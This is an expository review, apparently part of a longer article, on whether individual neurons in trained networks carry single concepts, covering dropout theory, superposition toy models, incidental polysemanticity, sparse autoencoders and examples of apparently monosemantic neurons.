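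Any noise with the same variance produces the same penalty, so silencing isn't essential to this effect. Srivastava and colleagues tried multiplying activations by random numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a variance of d/q. This worked about as well as ordinary dropout on handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.95% compared with 1.08% for dropout.

### Equal influence in linear networks

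The calculation above compares fixed sets of contributions, but training can adjust all the weights in a network. In *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018) worked out which weights dropout favours in networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function such as ReLU. We can measure a neuron's influence by multiplying the length of its incoming weight vector by the length of its outgoing weight vector. Dropout adds d/q times the sum of the squared influences to the expected error. Mianjy and colleagues proved that in any network that minimises this total, all hidden neurons have the same influence.

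The reason is easiest to see when the outgoing weights are the same as the incoming ones. As with word embeddings, rotating a linear hidden layer doesn't change the outputs if the next set of weights undoes the rotation. But it does change the influences, and therefore the penalty. If one neuron has more influence than another, some rotation shifts influence from the stronger to the weaker. Evening out the influences lowers the penalty because the penalty is a sum of squares. Dropout therefore gives single-neuron directions a special role they otherwise lack in a linear layer. In this version of the network, even a tiny dropout rate equalises the influences at every local minimum, meaning every set of weights that no small change can improve.

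The theorem assumes squared error, uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and a correct output that is exactly a linear function of the inputs. In simulations with 80 inputs and either 20 or 80 hidden neurons, the influences became equal during training, and did so faster at higher dropout rates.

Neurons can have equal influence without each one carrying every concept. Mianjy and colleagues also give a formula for the optimal outputs, which makes small cases easy to work out. In one such case, a network has two hidden neurons, matching incoming and outgoing weights, and d = 0.5. It receives one signal for "dog" and one for "car", and its task is to multiply each by a target strength. Dropout lowers both strengths by the same amount and removes any signal whose strength would fall below zero.

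| Target strengths (dog, car) | Best strengths with dropout | What the two neurons carry |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | One signal each, or any rotation of that code |
| 5 and 3 | 3 and 1 | Both signals on both neurons |
| 5 and 0.5 | 3.3 and 0 | "Dog" on both neurons |

If the two signals are equally strong, a local code is as good as any other, because both neurons have equal influence. With targets of 5 and 3, a local code would give the dog neuron an influence of 3 and the car neuron 1, for a penalty of 3² + 1² = 10. Mixing both signals into both neurons gives each an influence of 2 and lowers the penalty to 8, so here dropout does make neurons polysemantic. If "car" is very weak, the network stops representing it and uses both neurons for "dog".

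A network with spare neurons doesn't need to mix concepts. Suppose it has four neurons and final strengths of 3 for "dog" and 1 for "car". If three neurons are copies of a dog neuron and the fourth is a car neuron, each has an influence of 1. Their total penalty is 4, the lowest possible for those strengths, although some mixed codes have the same penalty. "Car" can therefore stay on one neuron despite dropout.

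It's unclear how much of this applies to ordinary networks. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis to linear networks with many layers and characterises the optimum for a subclass of problems, but it leaves open the case of nonlinear activation functions. The rotation argument doesn't apply to ReLU layers.

According to *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016), the dropout penalty in simple models without hidden layers is never negative and doesn't depend on the labels, but dropout in deep ReLU networks behaves differently from standard penalties. It even produces negative weights on some simple datasets where the correct output is the sum of the inputs. This counts against the idea that dropout always discourages neurons from offsetting each other.

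### Copies survive better than joint patterns

When many neurons add up their contributions to represent a concept, losing one changes the total only a little. Other codes lose the concept entirely when dropout removes a neuron they need, so for these codes we have to ask how often the concept survives a training step.

At a dropout rate of d = 0.5, a concept held by one neuron survives with probability 0.5. If two neurons hold copies and either is enough, the concept is lost only when dropout silences both, so it survives with probability 0.75. If the next layer needs both neurons to recognise the concept, it survives with probability 0.25. In general, a concept with k copies survives with probability 1 − dᵏ, and a concept that needs all of k neurons survives with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. With ten neurons and d = 0.5, these probabilities are 99.9% and 0.1%.

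The dense four-neuron code described earlier also does badly. It represents "dog" as (1, 0, 1, 1), so the pattern survives only if dropout keeps all three active neurons, which happens with probability 0.125.

Srivastava and colleagues make a similar point about conspiracies. They suggest that ten conspiracies of five people each are probably a better way to create havoc than one conspiracy that needs all fifty people to play their parts. If each person turns up with probability 0.8, all fifty turn up about once in 70,000 attempts, but at least one of the ten small groups is complete 98% of the time. Each small conspiracy still needs all five of its members, so this reasoning doesn't rule out small groups of neurons that depend on each other, provided there are several such groups.

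A distributed code can also survive dropout if it doesn't need every neuron. Suppose five neurons each give weak evidence for a concept, and any three of them are enough to recognise it. At d = 0.2, the concept survives with probability 0.94, compared with 0.8 if one neuron carries it. At d = 0.5, both probabilities are 0.5, so spreading the concept this way brings no benefit.

Dropout favours redundant codes and penalises codes that the next layer can read only from the complete pattern across neurons. The common claim that dropout encourages distributed representations is right if "distributed" means only that several neurons are involved. If it means that each neuron carries little information on its own, the claim is doubtful, because dropout often does the most damage to the codes that best fit that description.

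### Interactions between neurons

In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) used the same arithmetic to explain what dropout discourages networks from learning. They define an interaction effect of order k as the part of an output that depends on k variables together and can't be explained by any smaller group of them. The subject-verb agreement example is an interaction of order two. When the subject and verb are each singular or plural equally often, and independently of each other, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict whether they disagree.

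Dropout on a network's inputs provably multiplies the average size of a product of k variables by qᵏ, where q is the probability of keeping each variable. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the effect of one variable falls to a half and that of a product of four falls to about 6%. Dropout on a hidden layer scales the average weight update from an interaction between k of its neurons by the same factor. The network can still learn the interaction, but more slowly than it learns to add up separate neurons.

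This calculation leaves out the rescaling by 1/q that current implementations use. With rescaling, the average of a product of k neurons stays the same, but its variance becomes (1/qᵏ − 1) times the square of the product. At d = 0.5, the penalty on a contribution of 1 is then 1 if it comes from one neuron, 3 if it is the product of two, and 15 if it is the product of four. Dropout therefore still penalizes interactions, but now through noise.

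Lengerich and colleagues argue that this is useful because large networks can find so many spurious interactions. Among 25 variables there are 300 pairs and 2,300 triples. The researchers say that this growth in possible interactions and the factor qᵏ effectively cancel, but the cancellation is only rough. At d = 0.5, multiplying the counts by qᵏ gives 12.5 for single variables, 75 for pairs and 287.5 for triples.

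Their experiments do support the general point. They trained networks to predict noise from 25 random inputs, so any effect the networks learned was spurious. Dropout reduced the learned effects, especially higher-order ones, which depend on more inputs at once. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had a comparable effect only at strengths that made training unstable. In another experiment, they added a class to a document-classification task. This class was correct only when k extra variables all exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3, as one would expect if dropout also makes real interactions harder to learn.

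For a hidden layer, the relevant interactions are those between its own neurons. If earlier layers have computed whether the subject and verb agree, and one neuron represents the result, the next layer can use it without any interaction. Dropout could therefore encourage a network to represent a complicated property with a single neuron, or with several copies of that neuron. Lengerich and colleagues say their result explains why dropout tends to produce "specialized" neurons. This supports the expectation of dropout's inventors that individual neurons would become more meaningful by themselves.

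### The case for polysemantic neurons from coding theory

In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) argue that noise such as dropout discourages neurons with a single meaning. They treat a layer as a noisy channel, like a telephone line that loses parts of a message, and calculate how much information can get through.

Let C be the capacity of a layer without dropout. If the layer's code has no redundancy, each dropout layer destroys a fraction d of the remaining information, so only C(1 − d)ᴺ is left after N dropout layers. An error-correcting code, which can correct for missing neurons, can pass C(1 − d) through all N layers. With d = 0.2 and N = 5, it retains 80% of the capacity, compared with 33% for the code without redundancy.

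The proof treats a silenced neuron as an erasure, which is fairly easy to correct because the positions of the missing symbols are known. This requires that a neuron output exactly zero only when dropout has silenced it. A neuron with 256 distinguishable levels loses almost no capacity by giving up zero, since the remaining 255 levels can carry 7.994 bits instead of 8. But a neuron that can only be on or off would have a single level left and could carry no information. Many real neurons are closer to the second case than the proof suggests. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and the next layer receives the same zero whether the neuron is off or silenced.

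Marshall and Kirchner conclude that moderate noise should make a network's code more redundant, spreading each input's representation over several neurons, and that this discourages single-meaning neurons. The claim about single-meaning neurons needs more support, because copying such neurons also adds redundancy. In their illustration, a polysemantic code recovers from dropout while a single-meaning code loses information, but the single-meaning code has no copies of its neurons.

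A better reason to expect polysemantic neurons is that copying neurons is wasteful, as Srivastava and colleagues had already argued in 2014. They expected neurons in a layer to keep learning different things, and thought that making many copies of each neuron was as poor a remedy as simply repeating a message to protect it from noise.

A layer can protect concepts against the loss of any one neuron with fewer neurons than copying requires. Suppose neurons output +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", so that zero always means "silenced". Copying takes four neurons to protect two concepts, A and B, but three are enough if they output A, B and the product A × B. If dropout silences the neuron for A, multiplying the other two outputs recovers A. For ten concepts, copying takes twenty neurons, while the alternative takes eleven: one for each concept and one for the product of all ten. The product neuron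 responds to all ten concepts and doesn't match any concept people would normally name.

The advantage of this code depends on the dropout rate. Partial copying would instead use the three neurons to store A twice and B once. At d = 0.2, the product code preserves each concept with probability 0.93, while partial copying preserves them with an average probability of 0.88. At d = 0.5, both figures are 0.63, and at higher rates partial copying is better. Longer, more complex codes can do better than either.

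However, recovering A in this example requires a product of two neurons, and with ten concepts it requires a product of ten. Dropout penalizes such interactions, while copies need only addition. Coding theory therefore shows that a network could save neurons by making some of them polysemantic, but not that training with dropout would find such a code.

Marshall and Kirchner found that networks trained with more dropout had more redundant activations. They inferred redundancy from how steeply the variance falls from the layer's most active direction to its least active. Rotating the activations doesn't change this measure, so it can't show whether the neurons are copies or mixtures. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports that dropout reduced its estimate of the number of features in small networks by up to half, which either kind of redundancy could explain. Marshall and Kirchner say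 it is unclear whether spreading concepts over many neurons makes a layer as a whole easier to interpret.

### Dispensable neurons can still be informative

The theory gives good reasons to expect that networks trained with dropout will depend less on any one neuron. A single neuron can still reveal a lot about a concept, because its selectivity and decodability can stay the same or even improve as it becomes less necessary. In the earlier example, ten neurons together contribute about 0.91 to the output for a dog. Removing one after training reduces that to 0.82, which would probably make little difference. Yet each of the ten may be active for every dog and nothing else, in which case an observer could read the concept perfectly from any of them.

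Even the claim that no neuron is indispensable has limits, because backing up one concept uses neurons that could represent others. Suppose each neuron serves only one concept, and d = 0.5. A concept with no neuron causes an error of 1 each time it occurs. By the earlier formula, one neuron reduces the error to 0.5 and a second reduces it to 0.33, so the first removes 0.5 per occurrence and the second only 0.17. Giving the last free neuron to an existing concept that already has one is therefore better than giving it to a new concept only if the existing concept is more than three times as common.

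For other dropout rates, the existing concept has to be more than 1 + 2q/d times as common, which is 19 times at d = 0.1. A layer trained with mild dropout could therefore leave many concepts on just one neuron each if it has more concepts than neurons. Srivastava and colleagues recommend making up for dropout with larger layers. If n neurons are best without dropout, they advise at least n/q, or twice as many at d = 0.5. A larger layer has more room for copies.

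This calculation doesn't allow concepts to share neurons. When neurons are scarce, sharing them may be better than leaving some concepts out, even in a network trained without dropout.

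## The argument that concepts are spread out even without dropout

Long before anyone trained a network with dropout, researchers had reasons to expect concepts to be spread across neurons. If those reasons are right, single neurons are weak carriers of concepts mostly because of how networks store information, and dropout only adds to the weakness.

### Hinton's case from the 1980s

Geoffrey Hinton argued in the 1980s, before he helped invent dropout, that distributed representations are efficient and help networks generalise. In a 1986 chapter, he and his colleagues complained that many people assumed local codes were best because they are so simple and natural.

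Hinton's 1984 report on the subject describes an efficient alternative called coarse coding. Suppose 100 neurons represent where an object is in a picture. A local code could divide the picture into a 10 × 10 grid and assign one neuron to each square. Coarse coding could instead use four 5 × 5 grids, whose squares are twice as wide, with each grid shifted diagonally by a quarter of a square from the one before. An object then activates four neurons, one per grid. Each neuron alone only narrows the object's location to a twenty-fifth of the picture, but ignoring the edges, the four together place it in one of 400 small squares instead of 100. The scheme works best when there are few objects, because if several fall in the same few squares, the next layer can't match the active neurons to the objects.

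Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, gave automatic generalisation as another advantage. Suppose a layer represents "dog" as (1, 1, 1, 0), "wolf" as (1, 1, 0, 1) and "car" as (0, 0, 1, 1), and a neuron in the next layer has to learn which things can catch rabies. Its weights start at zero. If training raises the weights from the three neurons active for "dog" to a third each, the score for "dog" becomes 1. The score for "wolf" rises to 0.67 without any training on wolves, because two of those three neurons are also active for "wolf". In a local code, the score for "wolf" would have stayed at zero.

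Unfortunately, the score for "car" also rises to 0.33. Hinton knew about this problem. He listed the choice of patterns among several very hard problems, because the similarities between patterns determine both how a network generalises and which concepts interfere with each other (1984 report, quoted in the online discussion *Distributed Representations (1984) by Hinton*).

### Rotating a layer

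Hinton's arguments explain why a distributed code would be useful, but not why training would produce one. For a purely linear layer, the point about word embeddings is enough to explain this. The next set of weights can undo any rotation, so training doesn't favor aligning concepts with single neurons.

Suppose a layer of two neurons represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "car" as (0, 1). Rotating the activations by 45 degrees turns "dog" into (0.71, −0.71) and "car" into (0.71, 0.71). The first neuron is now equally active for dogs and cars, so it is polysemantic. But the two directions remain perpendicular, so a linear probe can recover either concept without interference from the other.

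This is why *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by whether directions overlap, not by what single neurons respond to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) also notes that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are as many neurons as concepts.

In a large linear layer, a concept is very unlikely to lie on a single neuron. A random direction of length 1 in a layer of 4,096 neurons has a typical weight of about 0.016 on each neuron, so a concept along such a direction is spread over thousands of neurons and barely visible on any one.

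A ReLU on each neuron breaks the symmetry between directions. In the rotated code, the ReLU leaves "car" at (0.71, 0.71) but changes "dog" to (0.71, 0). A picture that contains both gives (1.41, 0), which is the same as a dog at double strength, so the car is lost. In the original code, the same picture gives (1, 1) and the ReLU changes nothing. This favors putting each concept on its own neuron during training, but only weakly if dogs and cars rarely appear together.

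Dropout, the Adam optimiser and an L1 penalty can also break the symmetry. An L1 penalty penalises the sum of the absolute values of the network's activations, so the penalty for "dog" is 1 when it is represented as (1, 0) but 1.41 when it is represented as (0.71, −0.71). However, breaking the symmetry doesn't guarantee one concept per neuron, as the small linear networks trained with dropout showed.

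In small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, adding a ReLU to a linear hidden layer led many neurons to represent a single concept each. The rotation argument therefore accounts for weak neurons in layers without a ReLU, such as word embeddings, but researchers also find polysemantic neurons in layers with one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites an early example from an image network, a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies.

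### More concepts than neurons

The superposition hypothesis is an explanation that also applies to layers with a ReLU. According to this hypothesis, networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so some neurons have to represent several concepts.

The smallest case has two concepts and one neuron. If "dog" adds 1 to the neuron's value x and "car" subtracts 1, one ReLU in the next layer can detect dogs from x and another can detect cars from −x. This fails only when both concepts are present, because they cancel out. According to Shi and colleagues, as two such concepts become rarer, a readout with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, whereas a purely linear readout leaves at least half of each concept's variance unexplained.

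Elhage and colleagues studied larger cases with a toy model. A list f gives the strength of each concept in an input. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into a smaller number of neurons, x, and then tries to reconstruct it:

x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b) = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one concept. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the model reads each concept along the same direction it used to store it. Training, which doesn't use dropout, adjusts W and b to bring f′ close to f, with larger penalties for errors on more important concepts.

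With 20 concepts and 5 neurons, the version of the model without the ReLU always stored the five most important concepts and left out the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when every concept was always active, but when concepts were active less often, it stored more than five by letting their directions overlap.

When two neurons represent five equally important and equally rare concepts, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon, in which neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. Because the layer is linear, we can rotate the pentagon freely and point concept A along the first neuron.

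| Concept | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Reading when only A is active | After a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0 |

If A is active with a strength of 1, the layer's activations are (1, 0). Reading them along the five directions gives the correct reading of 1 for A, but also false readings of 0.31 for its neighbours B and E. The ReLU removes the negative readings for C and D. A bias of −0.31 removes the other two false readings, but also reduces the true one to 0.69. Making all five directions about 1.2 times as long and using a bias of −0.45 restores the true reading to 1. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models do combine a slight negative bias with longer directions.

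The first neuron alone doesn't reliably indicate A, even though A lies exactly along it. An activation of 0.31 could come from a weak A, a full-strength B or a full-strength E. The second neuron would distinguish these cases, because it is zero for A, positive for B and negative for E.

### Why concepts have to be rare

The pentagon arrangement fails when some concepts occur together. If A and C are both active, they largely cancel each other, and their combined activation points towards B, which lies between them. With the longer directions and the larger bias, the model outputs 0.45 for B and zero for everything else, so it misses A and C and wrongly detects B. A and B together cause a smaller error, because the model still detects both but outputs 1.45 for each instead of 1.

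The alternative is to give two concepts a neuron each and always guess the average for the other three. Suppose each concept is active independently, always with a strength of 1. If each is active 1% of the time, the expected squared error is about 0.0013 for the pentagon and 0.030 for the alternative. The errors are about equal at 25%. At 50%, the pentagon's error is 1.5, twice the alternative's.

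Leaving out a concept causes an error whenever it occurs, but storing it in an overlapping direction mostly causes errors when it occurs alongside another concept. If concepts occur independently, halving how often they occur roughly halves the error from leaving them out but cuts the error from overlap to about a quarter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the network must be able to tolerate small errors, and suggests that frequent or safety-critical concepts may need cleaner directions. Frequency had this effect in the toy model. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five concepts more common, the directions of the others moved away from it.

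They also varied which concepts occurred together. Concepts that often did tended to get perpendicular directions, or neighbouring ones when there were too few dimensions. Those that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions, like "dog" and "car" on one neuron. This could explain why polysemantic neurons often combine unrelated concepts, since concepts from different contexts can share a neuron and interfere little with each other.

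Overlap is much less of a problem in large layers. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon overlap by 0.31, but two random directions in a layer of 4,096 neurons typically overlap by only about 0.016. If 100 other concepts are active at full strength, their combined false reading is typically about 0.16, which a bias could mostly remove. If 10,000 are active, it is about 1.6, which is larger than the true reading. A layer can therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons, as long as only a small number are active for any one input.

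The number of neurons a layer needs depends on how the network reads concepts from them. Shi and colleagues review theoretical results on this. If the network reads each concept with its own weighted sum, and this has to work for every possible combination of k active concepts, the number of neurons must grow almost as fast as k². Methods that search for a small set of concepts to explain the activations can succeed with a number of neurons that grows roughly in proportion to k.

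### Superposition in layers with a ReLU

The pentagon sits in a linear layer, where concepts had no reason to align with neurons anyway. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons in its hidden layer. It had to output the absolute values of 100 concept strengths, which could now be negative. A ReLU layer can compute an absolute value exactly with two neurons, one for the positive side and one for the negative side:

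|f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f)

Forty neurons are therefore enough for 20 concepts without any sharing. The privileged basis favoured one concept per neuron, and each neuron did represent a single concept when concepts were active most of the time. But neurons represented several concepts at once when the concepts were rare enough, and the network still computed useful approximations of their absolute values.

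In between, neurons that served the most important concepts tended to have a single meaning, and others were highly polysemantic. Many had a large weight for one concept and smaller weights for others, so someone who looked only at a neuron's strongest activations would see one concept and miss the rest. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers had reported the same pattern in language models, where many neurons look easy to interpret until someone examines their weaker activations.

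### Sharing by accident

A shortage of neurons may not be necessary either. Lecomte et al. showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every concept to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it depends on chance at the start of training and doesn't help the network with its task.

An early report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, uses a variant of the toy model with at least as many neurons as concepts and an L1 penalty on the hidden layer. Each concept starts with small random weights on every neuron. Training to reconstruct the concept increases each weight in proportion to its size, but the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow while small ones vanish, until the concept has weight only on the neuron where it happened to start strongest.

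Two concepts may start strongest on the same neuron. With m neurons, this happens to any given pair with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, the concept with the larger weight displaces the other from the neuron. Both stay if the signs are opposite, and the neuron ends up, for example, at +1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes. With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m).

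For 256 concepts, this gives about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and about 4 in a layer of 4,096. The researchers' experiments over this range followed the formula closely. Making the layer larger helps only slowly, since by the formula the expected number falls below one only with more than about 16,000 neurons.

In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, adding an L1 penalty had the opposite effect and could remove superposition. When concepts outnumber neurons, the penalty can lead the network to drop the less important concepts instead of overlapping them. When neurons are plentiful, it forces each concept onto one neuron but doesn't ensure that different concepts end up on different neurons. A method that reduces superposition could therefore leave incidental polysemanticity untouched, or even cause it.

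Two concepts may end up on the same neuron by accident less often in ordinary networks. Here, each training input contained only one concept, so training never penalised the network for putting two on the same neuron. If dogs and aeroplanes sometimes appeared together, their signals would cancel, and training would favour separating them. The hidden neurons could also output negative values. A ReLU neuron would output zero for aeroplanes, so it couldn't carry both concepts this way.

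Lecomte et al. also name neural noise as a possible cause of incidental polysemanticity. Dropout is a form of noise, so this cause might overlap with the dropout argument.

### From toy models to real networks

The toy models show that neurons can become polysemantic without dropout. They are weaker evidence that superposition is the main cause of polysemanticity in real networks. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalise, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes, which they thought might partly be quirks of their model.

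The advantage of the toy models is that the researchers chose the concepts, so they knew how many there were, how often each occurred, and that they were independent. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) argues that in this situation one can confidently call a neuron polysemantic if it combines several concepts.

In a real network, researchers have to guess which concepts it represents. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things might respond to one property that nobody has thought to name. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that the inputs that activate a supposedly polysemantic language-model neuron may share a word form. For example, a neuron active for both river banks and savings banks could be detecting the word "bank", in which case it should not be counted as evidence of superposition.

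Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often find far more interpretable directions in a layer than it has neurons, which seems to be better evidence. But Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common tests. A high score on those tests therefore can't show that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

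A deeper dispute is whether a network has a definite list of concept directions. Whether a layer is in superposition depends on how one counts its concepts, even if the activations are the same. Suppose a layer of six neurons represents objects that can be red, green or blue and round, square or triangular. If the concepts are the three colours and the three shapes, there are six, and each can have its own neuron. If they are combinations such as "red square", there are nine, so their directions must overlap.

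An SAE doesn't show which list is right, because researchers choose the size of its dictionary. With nine items, it might learn one for each combination. With one item for every example, it could reconstruct the data perfectly without explaining anything. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) notes that Anthropic's dictionaries ranged from 4,096 items for a very small model to as many as 34 million for a large one. The larger figure is far more than the number of words in a model's vocabulary, so nothing forces the SAE to find basic building blocks. In a random sample of items from an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B, Grindrod found some as narrow as references to air-conditioning systems and descriptions of video compression standards.

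Grindrod also argues that being able to rebuild activations from a set of parts doesn't make those parts meaningful. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many of the columns would be duplicates, and a stock of them would be enough to rebuild many words. But the columns wouldn't help anyone understand what the words mean. Grindrod accepts that people can interpret many SAE items, unlike the paper columns, and takes this as some evidence that SAE items are real parts of meaning.

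These doubts affect the superposition argument more than the rotation argument, which doesn't require a complete list of concepts. The rotation argument applies to any concept that a linear layer represents as a direction, and a few successful probes are enough to show that such concepts exist. Superposition in a ReLU layer is harder to show, because it requires evidence that the layer represents more separate concepts than it has neurons.

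## The argument that some single neurons do carry concepts

The case that single neurons carry concepts rests mostly on examples. Since at least 2017, researchers have found neurons in trained networks that seem to respond to one recognisable thing. Such neurons are not entirely surprising, because a ReLU gives a layer a privileged basis, and even in the toy models of superposition some important concepts had a neuron of their own. Researchers disagree about how common these neurons are in real networks, and whether each one responds to only one thing, as it seems to.

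### A sentiment neuron and a Spider-Man neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training used no labels for which reviews were favourable. When the researchers fitted a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones, they found one neuron that was especially predictive of sentiment.

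They then tested that neuron on a set of 25,000 film reviews. A threshold on its activation alone classified 92.3% of them correctly, and a probe on all 4,096 neurons reached 92.9%, so the other 4,095 neurons added only about 145 correct answers. When the researchers fixed the neuron at a high or low value while the network was writing, the network wrote positive or negative reviews accordingly, which showed that the neuron influenced the output as well as indicating sentiment.

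Sentiment is probably a favourable case. It is one of the main ways product reviews differ and it helps predict many words, so training would have encouraged the network to represent it cleanly. The comparison also doesn't show that the other neurons lacked information about sentiment, since some may have carried copies of it.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes more varied examples in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of the character and pictures of the written word "spider". These images share almost no pixels, so a simple visual pattern can't explain the response.

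Another neuron responded to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. When the researchers put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP classified the image as a piggy bank. This suggests that the neuron affects what the model does, although the dollar signs presumably changed the activations of many other neurons too. Not all the neurons were perfectly selective. One for Donald Trump also responded, more weakly, to politicians who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

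### Strong activations and ordinary ones

Researchers often name a neuron after the inputs that activate it most strongly, but this can mislead them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neurons in an early language model. The sentences that most activated a neuron often had an obvious theme, but the apparent theme could change when the sentences came from a different collection. If a neuron responds to dogs, contracts and dates, it will look like a dog neuron to researchers who test it only on articles about pets.

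Even a representative collection wouldn't solve the whole problem, because a neuron's strongest activations are rare. Suppose that in every thousand words, a neuron has an activation of 10 for one word, always in a sentence about dogs, and an activation of 0.5 for 200 others. That one word contributes 10 to the neuron's total activation and the other 200 contribute 100, so a description based on dogs would account for about 9% of the total.

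*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) similarly reports that in image networks, the highest range of a neuron's activations accounts for only a very small share of its causal effect, and that the inputs that cause lower activations are often very different. Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect of those lower activations, not just how often they occurred, so their result already accounts for any filtering of weak activations by later layers, like that done by the negative bias in the toy models. They recommend describing a neuron as a weighted combination of several concepts.

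Their finding doesn't undermine the sentiment result, because Radford and colleagues tested the neuron on every review in the test set, including those that barely activated it. It's more of a problem for neurons that researchers identified only from a page of striking pictures.

### Letting a probe use only k neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, generalized the kind of test used on the sentiment neuron. They fitted linear probes to detect a concept from at most k neurons, and varied k. If a probe with k = 1 does about as well as one with many neurons, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept. If performance keeps improving as k rises, the information is spread over several neurons.

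Finding the best set of neurons is difficult because a layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 8.4 million pairs and nearly 10¹⁶ sets of five. The researchers first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with the concept and inputs without it. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best subset of the remaining neurons. For larger k, they fitted a probe to many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, and repeated the process.

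They scored each probe on new examples by combining two measures. Precision is the share of the probe's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. The combined score, called F1, is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a neuron fires for French nouns and nothing else, and a quarter of the words in French text are nouns. As a detector of French words, it has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. High precision with low recall suggests that a neuron represents something narrower than the concept, while low precision with high recall suggests something broader, or several unrelated things.

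Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 concepts in seven language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The concepts included natural languages, programming languages, parts of speech and people's occupations. Some neurons, mostly in the middle layers, seemed to be dedicated to a single property of the surrounding text. One appeared to respond only to French text, and the researchers found similar evidence for Python code.

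In early layers, by contrast, many neurons responded to a large collection of unrelated word sequences, and the probes had to combine a few of them to pick out one sequence. Suppose one neuron fires for "hot dog", "prime minister" and "carbon dioxide", and another for "hot dog", "traffic light" and "stock exchange". If all five phrases are equally common, either neuron alone detects "hot dog" with a precision of one third and an F1 of 0.5. Adding the two activations gives 2 for "hot dog" and 1 for the other four phrases, so a probe with k = 2 makes no mistakes.

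The researchers estimated that the first quarter of the layers use much more superposition than the rest, although they inferred this from the weights and toy models. In larger models, concepts were on average concentrated in fewer neurons, but the pattern varied between concepts. Some acquired a dedicated neuron only in a larger model, others split into narrower concepts, and many showed no clear change.

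A high score also depends on the comparison examples. If researchers compare politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to any person's name will look like a politician neuron. If they compare them with other people's names, a neuron that responds to politics in general will also look like one. One way to test for language neurons is to average each neuron's activation over a whole passage, so a neuron that responds only to French nouns could separate French passages from English ones just as well as a neuron that responds to all French words.

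Gurnee and colleagues accept that they can't prove any neuron has only one meaning, because that would require testing it on everything else it might respond to. Their method gives much stronger evidence that an observer can detect French from one neuron than that the neuron responds to nothing else.

### Small groups of neurons

Some of the best recent evidence concerns groups of neurons. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that do most of the addition in Llama-3.1-8B, using a method that avoids the problem of top-activating examples.

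They first looked for directions that carry the information the model needs. For example, they took activations from "six months after October" and copied them, along a few directions, into "two months after April". If those directions carry the starting month, the model should answer "December", which is two months after October. They adjusted the directions to make such swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible.

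Each neuron in the layer also has a list of output weights, which forms a direction. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of this direction's length lay within the directions that carried the answer. They kept the neurons that scored above 0.4, whereas a random direction would score about 0.06. This gave 28 neurons for plain addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. The 28 addition neurons included all the neurons for hours, months and weekdays except one for hours. The researchers selected the neurons for what they contribute to the answer before examining what activates them.

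One of the 28 neurons responds to the total of two numbers, and its response repeats every time the total rises by ten. It therefore reacts in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00, where the totals are 13, 13 and 33. Someone who saw only these examples might think the neuron had several unrelated meanings and call it polysemantic.

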